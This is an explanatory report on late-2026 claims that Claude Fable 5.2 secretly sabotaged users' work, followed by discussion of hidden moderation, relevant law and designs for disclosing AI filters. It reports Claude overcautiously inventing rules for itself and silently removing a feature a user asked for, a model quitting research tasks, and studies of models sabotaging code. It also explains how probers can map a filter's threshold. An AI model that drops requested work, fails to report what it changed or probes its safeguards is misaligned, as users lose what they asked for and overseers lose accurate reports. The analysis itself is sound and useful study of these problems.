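Edwin Wee Arbus, of Anthropic's communications team, replied to Schirano on 25 November that the company does not "degrade answers about AI research at serving time", meaning while the model is answering customers. Two days later he wrote in a longer post that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". He attributed some of the anger to screenshots of the outdated Fable 5 system card. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) points out that the company had issued no formal statement, although Arbus wrote as "we".

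Arbus did confirm one limit, which Anthropic had announced when it launched the model on 9 November. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the relevant passage from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). During training, Anthropic held back the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development, so Fable 5.2 is only about as good as the cheaper Opus 5.5 in areas such as improving the design of language models and tuning kernels (the low-level programs that run on AI chips). Anthropic said the change did not affect ordinary machine learning research or programming, and that it does not alter these abilities while serving the model.

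Like earlier versions, Fable 5.2 also has visible filters for a small set of topics in AI development, including kernels for certain unusual chips. In the API, a refusal from one of these filters carries the category "frontier_llm". KIberblick notes that, according to Anthropic, harmless machine learning work can trigger such a refusal. A developer who suspects a filter can therefore at least check for a visible one.

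Arbus suggested that many of the other complaints were caused by "overcaution", in which Claude makes rules for itself during a long task and then follows them too strictly. For example, it might decide early on to leave some sensitive data alone, and hours later undo a change because it conflicts with that decision. Arbus said that Anthropic had seen this in its own work and in Opus 5.5, which did not have the training changes. He advised users to have Claude review the rules it had made and remove those they did not want. He also asked affected users for their session IDs so that Anthropic could look up what had happened.

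Overcaution plausibly explains how Claude could override an instruction without a filter, but not why it would settle on a particular rule. Training probably has a lot to do with that. Breunig makes a similar point about reports involving privacy and copyright, where he expects Claude to fall back on its training. Anthropic may therefore be right that it never trained Claude to sabotage work, even if its training led Claude to drop Keeper's feature. The main harm to the customer is the same either way, because Claude did not report the change.

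### How much the November evidence shows

Schirano's evidence, as reported, was the weakest. He described what Claude did and said it had admitted to mistakes. Breunig, who founded the AI company Cmpnd, argues that such an admission proves nothing, because a model will almost always apologise to an angry user, even for a good decision. He suggests that readers test this by pretending to be upset about work that went well.

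If Claude admitted fault in 95% of the cases where it did something wrong and in 90% of those where it did not, an admission would be almost no evidence of wrongdoing. The likelihood ratio would be 95/90, so an admission would multiply the odds of wrongdoing by only about 1.06. Breunig still thinks users should ask a model why it did something, because the answer can point to a forgotten instruction hundreds of lines earlier. The user can then look for that instruction in the record instead of relying on the model's explanation.

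Astropulse's audit by Gemini has a similar weakness. A model asked to look for sabotage may call ordinary bad code sabotage, and he reported no comparison with code from another source. A fairer test would mix programs written by Claude, Gemini and people, remove the names, and have reviewers mark needless slowdowns in all of them. The 1.6-fold speedup is better evidence because anyone with both versions can time them. But it shows only that Claude's changes slowed the program, and a misjudged attempt to improve it could have done the same.

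The comparison of training steps is also hard to interpret, because a step can involve any number of pictures. If the first model had trained on 16 pictures per step and the second on 128, the second would have processed more pictures (512,000 versus 384,000) in a sixth as many steps. Settings such as the size of each adjustment also matter, and one run of each model is not enough to measure how much the results vary by chance.

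Other AI tools fail in similar ways. Breunig describes running unusual experiments in which a passing remark would lead Claude to change several variables in the next run without telling him. He then had to find the changes and repeat the work. He saw the same thing with GPT and with GLM, a Chinese model, and says it also happens with models stripped of their safety training. The problem largely went away when he gave Claude written instructions to change one thing at a time. This suggests that Claude had been guessing badly at what he wanted, because better instructions would be unlikely to stop a filter designed to weaken its answers.

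A model can also give up on a task. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) cites the system card for the 5.2 models, which shows that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. A user who received such a result might well suspect that Anthropic had blocked the work.

Keeper's logs are the best evidence from November because they record a sequence of events. If the extracts are accurate and complete enough, they show that Claude removed a feature its user had asked for and did not say so. However, they are little evidence of a hidden filter. Dating preferences are unrelated to the subjects of Fable's known filters or the training limit, and Kozloski described Claude as following rules of its own. Most likely, the model itself chose to remove the feature. His claim about the IQ model is weaker,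 since estimating intelligence is difficult and a poor result can occur without sabotage.

Models have made harmful choices of this kind in tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes case studies in which leading models sabotaged code while working as autonomous agents. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues) tested four earlier Claude models as research assistants inside an AI company. According to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*, none sabotaged the work unprompted. But when the test began partway through a task that already contained sabotage, one model, Mythos Preview, continued it 7% of the time. These scenarios differ too much from building a dating app to show how often customers encounter such behaviour.

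The number of complaints is also a poor guide, because reports of the worst experiences spread furthest. Suppose 100,000 developers each gave Claude 20 long tasks in a week, and one task in 10,000 went wrong in a way that looked deliberate. That would produce 200 alarming stories without any interference. When Breunig wrote on 27 November, he had seen screenshots and hearsay but no full records or experiments that others could repeat.

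### Suspicions that companies confirmed or explained

In September 2025, people using GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticed that the tone of its replies could change in the middle of an emotional conversation. Some inspected the data sent to their browsers and reported an unfamiliar model name, "gpt-5-chat-safety". Within days, Nick Turley of OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT was switching models without notifying users. OpenAI had announced at the start of the month that it would soon move some sensitive conversations to a different model. The model name was much stronger evidence of the switch than the change in tone.

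Asking ChatGPT which model was active was more useful than asking Claude whether it had sabotaged something, because OpenAI had said that ChatGPT would answer correctly. Even so, a record made by the service is more reliable evidence than a model's account of itself.

In the Codex case of February 2026, the user who noticed GPT-5.3-Codex slowing down found the name GPT-5.2 in his logs, which proved that a different model had answered. A user who opened the logs could discover the substitution the same day. The name could not show why the model had changed, because a faulty router or a shortage of computing power would have left the same name. According to OpenAI's documentation, the reason was suspected misuse for hacking.

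The faults in Claude during August and September 2025 took much longer to explain. Users complained that its answers had become worse, and some suspected Anthropic of lowering quality to save money. On 17 September, the company publicly blamed three overlapping bugs and said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. The first bug had started on 5 August, about six weeks earlier. At first, it sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later.

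Few users could have measured the fault in its early stage. If normal answers pass a check 90% of the time and faulty ones 70%, detecting a fault in 0.8% of answers requires checking about 300,000. But the bad answers were concentrated in certain conversations, because once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, later requests in the same conversation usually went there too. One developer could get a long run of bad answers while a colleague noticed nothing, which looks very much like a filter aimed at a particular person.

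Another bug was easier to detect because it occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Normal answers almost never contain such characters, so one example was strong evidence that something had gone wrong. It was also evidence of a fault rather than a hidden filter, since a company trying to weaken answers unnoticed would have no reason to add those characters.

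In spring 2026, users of the programming tool Claude Code again reported a decline. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described their complaints on 14 April. Ten days later, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had acknowledged a series of engineering mistakes, after first implying that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. According to *Anthropic denies intentional slowdown of Claude Code* (Çıtak, 2026), the company still denied having weakened the tool on purpose.

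There was a real decline behind that dispute, but the most striking benchmark figure was poor evidence for it. TechDefused reports that a testing platform called BridgeBench found that Claude's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, moving it from second to tenth place in the platform's rankings. An outside researcher, Paul Calcraft, pointed out that the two runs had used different sets of tasks, and that performance on comparable tasks had changed only modestly.

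Part of the change was deliberate. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that Anthropic had changed the default to medium reasoning effort, which users could raise with a command. This differed from both a fault and a filter because it applied to everyone who kept the default, whatever they asked about. A user could test for it by running the same task at medium and higher effort.

In all four cases, users were right that something had changed. This doesn't show that such suspicions are usually right, because mistaken ones seldom lead to a public explanation and are easily forgotten. The cases do show that users are better at noticing a change than at finding its cause. Model names revealed the two reroutings within days, but the two sets of faults became clear only weeks later, when Anthropic examined its own systems.

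### Telling the causes apart

Users who get bad answers can look for patterns that make one cause more likely than another.

| Possible cause | Pattern to look for | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent fallback | A change in speed or style on certain subjects | The name of the answering model in the service's logs |
| Silent degradation by a filter | Worse answers on certain subjects, perhaps only for some accounts | Matched requests and the provider's record of firings |
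| Limit set in training | The same weakness for every customer from the day of release | Repeated benchmarks and the provider's account of the training |
| Model's own choice | Behaviour that depends on earlier instructions or notes | A full log of the session, and repeated runs without those notes |
| Fault | A decline that starts suddenly and affects unrelated subjects | Repeated benchmarks and the provider's engineering records |
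| Changed default setting | A decline that disappears when the user restores the old setting | The same tasks run at both settings |

Filters and faults can produce some of the same patterns. A filter can start as suddenly as a fault, and a fault can appear to target particular users, as the 2025 routing bug did. If a log lists the right model, the answer didn't come from a fallback, but it may still have been silently degraded.

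Benchmark scores also leave the cause unclear. Breunig notes that Fable 5.2 scores below GLM-5.3 on tests of AI development. That fits the limit Anthropic says it set in training, but a filter that weakened every such answer from the first day would produce the same score. A tester could try to distinguish the two by varying the accounts and the wording of the tasks. A limit set in training is part of the model's weights, so it should affect all the requests to a similar degree. A filter would probably miss some because it has to detect a request before it can act.

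Anthropic says that the training limit on Fable 5.2 does not affect traditional machine learning, but KIberblick argues that the company cannot rule out effects on work that users consider ordinary. If training that held back kernel skills also made the model slightly worse at building image generators, Astropulse could have received worse help even if there was no filter and no one intended to harm his project. A reasonable test would be to give Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 the same image-training tasks. If the newer model did worse on them but better on other programming, the training limit would be a likely cause.

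Keeper's case would be easier to test because the disputed change was a specific feature. An engineer could ask Claude in a series of new sessions to let users filter matches by skin tone, and in an equal number to let them filter by height. If Claude added both options in new sessions but removed the skin-tone option when it had its old notes, Arbus's explanation would fit well. If it also removed the skin-tone option in new sessions but kept the height option, the cause would more likely be a preference from training or a filter on the subject. To tell those two apart, the engineer would need Anthropic's records of what the company had added to the requests and whether any filter had been triggered.

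## Surveys, law and the case for telling users

The developers who accused Claude of sabotage in November 2026 could see bad results but not their cause. Social media users have faced similar uncertainty for much longer, because platforms sometimes hide people's posts without telling them. Most of the surveys and law on hidden restrictions therefore concern social media, and only some of this material applies to chatbots.

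### Surveys about shadowbanning

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, published a study of shadowbanning in 2022. Platforms often denied the practice by defining it narrowly, as making a post invisible to everyone except its author. Nicholas (2022), in *Shadowbanning*, explains that users also meant posts missing from a hashtag, usernames missing from search suggestions and posts pushed down other people's feeds. CDT therefore counted as shadowbanning any case in which a platform hides content or reduces its visibility without informing the user.

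CDT surveyed American social media users and interviewed about three dozen people, including users who believed they had been shadowbanned and employees who designed moderation policies. In the survey, 9.2% of 1,006 people said they had been shadowbanned, most often on Facebook, according to the media law blog Inforrm (2022). CDT's research director, Thakur, writes in *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"* that the people who reported this were disproportionately male, Republican, Hispanic or non-cisgender. They most often blamed their political views (39%) or their positions on social issues (29%).

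The CDT (2022) survey counted people who believed they had been shadowbanned, whether they had "known" without any notice from the platform or only suspected it. Respondents then reported what had first made them realise or suspect it, with options that included fewer likes and comments, a warning from friends, and a post that did not appear when they looked from another account. A drop in likes is weak evidence, much like one bad answer from a chatbot, while a post that a second account cannot see is strong evidence. The true share could be below 9.2%, because some suspicions are wrong, or above it, because some people never notice a well-hidden restriction.

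Companies gave innocent explanations for some well-known cases. When Twitter's search box stopped suggesting the names of several prominent Republicans, Twitter blamed a bug that affected hundreds of thousands of accounts of all political leanings. TikTok blamed a technical glitch when view counts for Black Lives Matter hashtags dropped sharply. As with the faults in Claude in 2025, users noticed a real change but could not see its cause. In CDT's interviews, people described isolation and a deep distrust of content moderation in general, and some felt gaslit by company denials.

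The University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* describes members of marginalised groups testing one another's suspicions and reporting what they find, which the researchers call "collaborative algorithm investigation". This works because other people can look for the same fixed post. A chatbot's answer has no original to compare it with, so chatbot users will probably miss more real alterations and raise more false alarms.

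The harm also differs, because a shadowban keeps a speaker from an audience, whereas an altered answer can mislead the person who asked for it. CDT's survey predates ChatGPT, so its 9.2% figure doesn't measure how many chatbot users suspect a hidden filter. The finding that applies better to chatbots is that people who get no explanation come up with their own, and often assume that the company is hostile to them.

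### What a notice changes

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two experiments on 200,000 members of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Both tested what happens when a platform hides offensive material without telling the people who wrote it. The first, in 2022, hid comments only after a member had reported them, and cut views of offensive comments by 12%. The second, which began in November 2023, scored posts as soon as members wrote them and cut views of offensive posts by 95%.

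Neither trial significantly changed how often people visited, how much they read or how much they wrote, and members wrote as many offensive posts and comments as before. A provider could welcome the fact that silent filtering did not drive members away, but it did not teach them the rules either. Grüning and Katsaros contrast their result with an earlier study of Facebook, in which people who were told that the platform had removed their comment became less likely to post similar ones, while hiding comments without notice had no such effect.

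The contrast is suggestive, but the Facebook study changed two things at once, because comments that came with a notice also disappeared completely. The Nextdoor trials also provide more evidence about readers than about offenders. In the month after joining the first trial, members wrote only about one reported offensive comment per 80 people.

A notice that explains little can leave people dissatisfied. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites a survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts had been removed. Only 18% thought the removal was appropriate, 37% did not understand the reason and 29% were frustrated. Explanations seem to help. *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (2024) cites research linking them to greater perceived fairness. But openness can also reduce trust. In a study reported in Fox Business' *Social media users spend less time and lose trust in platforms*,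 51% of independents and 37% of Democrats said they trusted a platform less after seeing blocked or labelled content.

### How chatbot users rate refusals

The closest experiment on chatbots found that people preferred a concealed refusal to an open one. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 people in the United States eight prewritten answers each. Participants imagined asking each question for a given reason, either harmless or malicious, and then rated the answer on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and frustration.

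The five kinds of answer were a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, an offer of safer information, and what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance. In partial compliance, the chatbot gives an answer that looks cooperative but is deliberately vague, and it doesn't say that it has declined, which makes this close to silent degradation.

Full answers scored best and flat refusals worst. Partial compliance lowered ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. This held even for transparency, although the flat refusal openly told users that the chatbot would not help. Refusals with an explanation scored between partial compliance and flat refusals, and slightly better than offers of safer information, especially on transparency. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarises other user studies with similar results, which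 found that people generally prefer refusals with reasons and alternatives.

Participants rated each answer immediately and did not have to use it. The results therefore show that a vague answer is more pleasant to read than a refusal, but not how people would react if they relied on it and later learned it was deliberately vague. According to Fortune (2026), critics of Claude Fable 5's hidden limits felt that a tool should either do what the user asked or say that it wouldn't. These critics were mostly AI specialists and may not represent the wider public.

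In a better experiment, researchers would give people a task with a checkable result and alter some of the model's answers. They could tell one group about the alteration immediately and another only after the task, then compare the groups' errors and trust in the service.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) leaves platforms little room for secret shadowbanning. Leerssen (2023) describes the practice as secretly demoting users in a platform's recommendations, and Article 17 of the act mentions demotion by name. As reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the article requires hosting services to give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" for four types of restriction:

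- making a user's content less visible, including by removing or demoting it
- stopping or restricting payments
- suspending or ending the service, in whole or in part
- suspending or closing the account.

The duty applies when the service acts because the user's information is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The statement must identify the restriction, the facts and rule behind it, any use of automation and the ways to appeal. It is due by the day the restriction starts.

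There are three exceptions. A service need not give reasons when it restricts deceptive, high-volume commercial content, such as spam, or when it has no contact details for the user. Orders from public authorities fall under a separate article with its own rules on informing people. No exception covers people probing a filter, so a political disinformation network that sells nothing would normally be entitled to reasons, even though it could use them to improve its next attempt. However, the reasons need only be as precise as is "reasonably possible under the given circumstances", which may allow a platform to withhold details that would help such a network.

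Whether Article 17 applies to a chatbot's answers is unsettled, partly because it covers only hosting services. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* defines these as services that store information provided by a user at that user's request. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT qualifies because it stores users' prompts and the custom versions of ChatGPT that they create. The law professor Joan Barata told Tech Policy Press that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of the act's three main categories. Ershad (2026) also thinks the existing categories are inadequate and proposes a new one, "Enhanced Generative Intermediaries".

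The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation did not settle whether ChatGPT is a hosting service, because scholars disagree about whether search engines are hosting services. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that it is also unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

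The second reason is that Article 17 concerns information provided by the user, whereas the model writes the answer, so the rule on reduced visibility fits altered answers poorly. A better argument starts from the prompt, which the user provides. If a filter flags a prompt as breaking the terms and passes it to a weaker model, the provider has arguably suspended part of the service because of something the user wrote. Legal commentary already treats slowing down a user's service as a partial suspension. The provider could reply that it suspended nothing, since the user still got an answer. If a court accepted that ChatGPT is a hosting service, Article 17 would apply more clearly to closing an account because of its prompts or removing a custom version that a user had built.

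The designation does bring other duties, which OpenAI must meet by January 2027. It must assess and reduce risks in areas such as elections, health and fundamental rights, and submit to independent audits. Approved researchers will be able to request data to study these risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the risk assessment could extend to the chat function as a "related system". If so, researchers might be able to find out how often ChatGPT silently reroutes questions about, for example, voting, but the users who asked those questions would still not be notified.

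Other legal arguments against shadowbanning apply less well to altered answers. OBSERVACOM's *Shadow banning* (2025) cites the Inter-American Court of Human Rights for the principle that expression and its dissemination are inseparable. This principle helps someone whose post a platform has hidden, but a person who receives a weakened answer is a reader rather than a speaker, and would have to rely on a right to receive information.

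### The AI Act and consumer law

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems directly, but none of its main transparency rules requires a provider to announce each altered answer. Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, and must mark synthetic content. Developers of general-purpose models must also describe their models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on them. A business customer could argue that this description should mention a deliberate limit, but that argument concerns documentation, not a right to notice. According to AI Forensics' *Governing AI Search*, there is a gap between the DSA and the AI Act, because the DSA focuses on material from users and the AI Act on safety before release.

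Consumer law gives paying users a more direct route. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, the blogger mkotlikov complained of "premium rates for degraded output". The EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services requires a service to match its contract and to perform as consumers can reasonably expect. A provider can depart from those expectations only if it specifically told the consumer how it would do so and the consumer separately agreed. If a problem with a continuing service becomes apparent during the contract, the provider has to prove that the service met the required standard. This would help a user who suspects a filter but has no logs, though silent degradation is designed to keep the problem from becoming apparent. EU law also prohibits companies from misleading consumers by leaving out information they need to make a purchasing decision.

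The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, including omissions likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. AT&T paid $60 million in 2019 to settle FTC charges that it had slowed customers' "unlimited" mobile data without adequately telling them. In France, Apple paid a €25 million fine in 2020 for failing to tell iPhone owners that software updates could slow older phones.

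Both cases show that undisclosed degradation can break existing law, but a chatbot case would be harder to prove. Anyone can measure a phone's speed, and "unlimited" was a clear promise. A provider that promised to announce every fallback and then made one silently would be in a similar position to AT&T. A provider whose terms prohibited the restricted use, as Anthropic's did for building competing models, would have a better defence. Anthropic had also disclosed the Fable 5 limits, but in a paragraph of a 319-page technical document, which may not be prominent enough for ordinary customers. Most of the organisations it expected to affect were probably businesses, which the EU directive does not protect, so they would have to rely on their contracts.

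The FTC has also shown an interest in hidden restrictions for political reasons. According to Tech Policy Press, it asked the public in 2025 for examples of technology platforms that had "denied or degraded" users' access, though a request for comments creates no new duty.

### The dispute over secrecy

Even critics of shadowbanning accept that it can be useful. Nicholas cites a troll who tries every misspelling of a slur to find one that gets through, and a foreign disinformation network that experiments with liking its own posts. Both would benefit if the platform reported every block. A clear signal from an AI filter would also make probing it much faster. Anthropic added that hidden filters can be narrower and so affect fewer innocent users.

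*Content Moderation with Shadowbanning* models a platform whose users enjoy posting and reading but may dislike extreme posts. In the model, hidden moderation attracts more users and earns more profit than openly removing posts. It also makes society better off if users think it moderately likely. But the platform restricts more content than it would if it moderated openly. The basic model also doesn't include anyone like an engineer who builds on a bad answer.

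One argument against secrecy, made by Nicholas, is that a system that shadowbans automatically has no way of correcting its mistakes. FIRE, an American free speech organisation, calls such decisions "unappealable by design". Hidden alterations can also corrupt bias audits and make users doubt normal answers. A safety tester who unknowingly measures weakened answers may underestimate what the model can do without the filter.

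Determined attackers expect filters and have the skill and accounts to test for them, but ordinary users seldom do. Secrecy may therefore fail first against the attackers it is meant to deceive, while users whose answers were altered by mistake remain unaware the longest. It should still work against casual attackers, who may give up after a few poor answers.

As with decoys, secrecy also lasts longer when a task's answers are slow or expensive to check, but honest users then take longer to notice a mistake. Secrecy therefore tends to work best where it can harm honest users most, which supports keeping it for requests they almost never make. Nicholas similarly recommends that platforms shadowban only people trying to get around moderation, and that they publicly disclose when they do so.

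### Kerckhoffs's principle

Opponents of secret filters often appeal to a rule from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should remain secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

The principle works for ciphers because a key is random, easy to replace and impossible to guess piece by piece. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a wrong guess rules out only one of them. A learned filter has no such key, and an attacker instead wants to find the boundary between permitted and forbidden requests. If the filter has a single threshold, one well-chosen request can rule out half the possibilities. The provider also can't easily replace the boundary, because a new filter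 trained for the same purpose will usually have a similar one.

Publishing a filter's weights can make it less secure because it allows unlimited private testing, as with Stable Diffusion's filter. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't disprove this, but it is still good advice for planning. Attackers may eventually learn how a filter works, and a provider should know how well the filter would work if they did.

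The principle also concerns a system's design rather than what it reveals about each request. Cryptographers publish their designs but limit feedback. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could decrypt a message by sending altered versions to a server and watching for a particular error. The remedy was to make the server respond the same way to different faults. The design stayed public, and an honest user could still see that the connection had failed. The equivalent for an AI filter would be to describe the filter publicly and refuse requests visibly, without revealing exactly what triggered the refusal.

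### Designs between full notice and secrecy

Providers have several options between explaining every firing and hiding all of them, and they can combine them.

| Design | What the user learns | What a prober learns |
|---|---|---|
| Notice without a reason | That the filter fired | Up to one bit per request |
| Notice with a coarse category | Also the general subject | Slightly more, mostly about overlapping subjects |
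| Delayed notice | That an earlier answer was altered | The same as from an immediate notice, but later |
| Published rates | How common alterations are | Almost nothing about a particular request |
| Disclosure to outside auditors | Whether an independent body found problems | Nothing, unless the auditors' material leaks |
| Limits on accounts that probe | Everything the normal notices contain | Only what each account reveals before it reaches the limit |

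A notice that gives no reason prevents the worst outcome for honest users, trusting a deliberately weakened answer. Both the Reddit survey and the experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggest that users will find such a notice unsatisfying. The notice also gives anyone probing the filter the clear yes or no that the fastest searches depend on.

Adding a category helps honest users more than probers, who usually know the subject already. The category may not need to be very detailed. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), people reporting offensive posts saw either no list of rule categories, a simple list or a detailed one. Their average ratings of transparency ranged from 5.27 to 5.35, with no significant differences. But someone whose own request has been blocked may care more about the reason than someone reporting another person's post.

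Delay is harder to assess because neither the social media trials nor the chatbot experiment tested it. If notices arrived a day late, a prober who needs ten answers to locate a threshold, and bases each request on the previous result, would take ten days instead of a few minutes. But the prober could also send 1,023 requests with evenly spaced scores on the first day and find the threshold just as precisely the next morning. Even a daily total would be enough, because the number of times the filter fired would show where the threshold lies. Delay therefore works best with a cap on requests or monitoring for unusual volume. It also means that an honest user could act on a bad answer before the notice arrives. Where Article 17 applies, a late notice would also break the law.

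Published rates are most useful when providers break them down by subject. Most users could infer from Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% for all traffic that they had little to fear, but the estimate did not help an AI researcher judge a particular answer. Suppose a provider reported that it altered 5% of answers about training infrastructure, and that altered answers were five times as likely as normal ones to fail a check. A researcher whose answer failed could then put the chance of alteration at about 21%. However, users cannot verify the rate.

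Auditors with access to the provider's records could verify it. If they drew 100,000 requests at random and found that the filter had fired on 30, they could conclude that the true rate was probably between 0.02% and 0.04%. They could estimate the share of firings that were mistakes to within about six percentage points by reading 300 chosen at random. An outsider might need many thousands of answers just to establish that a filter existed.

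The Nextdoor trials show that this kind of access can work for hidden moderation. The company built the filters and supplied the data with users' identities removed. It reviewed the paper for factual accuracy and confidential information, while the academics controlled the analysis and the decision to publish. An audit of a chatbot would be more intrusive, because the auditors would have to read people's requests. It would also find mistakes only in the answers it sampled, so most affected users would still not know they had received a bad answer.

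A provider can also keep telling users when they trigger the filter and restrict the accounts that exploit these notices. Suppose it suspends an account for review after it triggers the filter ten times in a month. If half of a prober's requests trigger the filter, each account yields about 20 clear answers. A search that needs 800 answers, as in one of Nelson and colleagues' examples, would then take about 40 accounts. Someone who triggers the filter by mistake three times a month would never reach the limit. There is little public evidence on how well such limits work against attackers with many accounts. The limits would also stop bias researchers, so the provider would need a way to approve them in advance.
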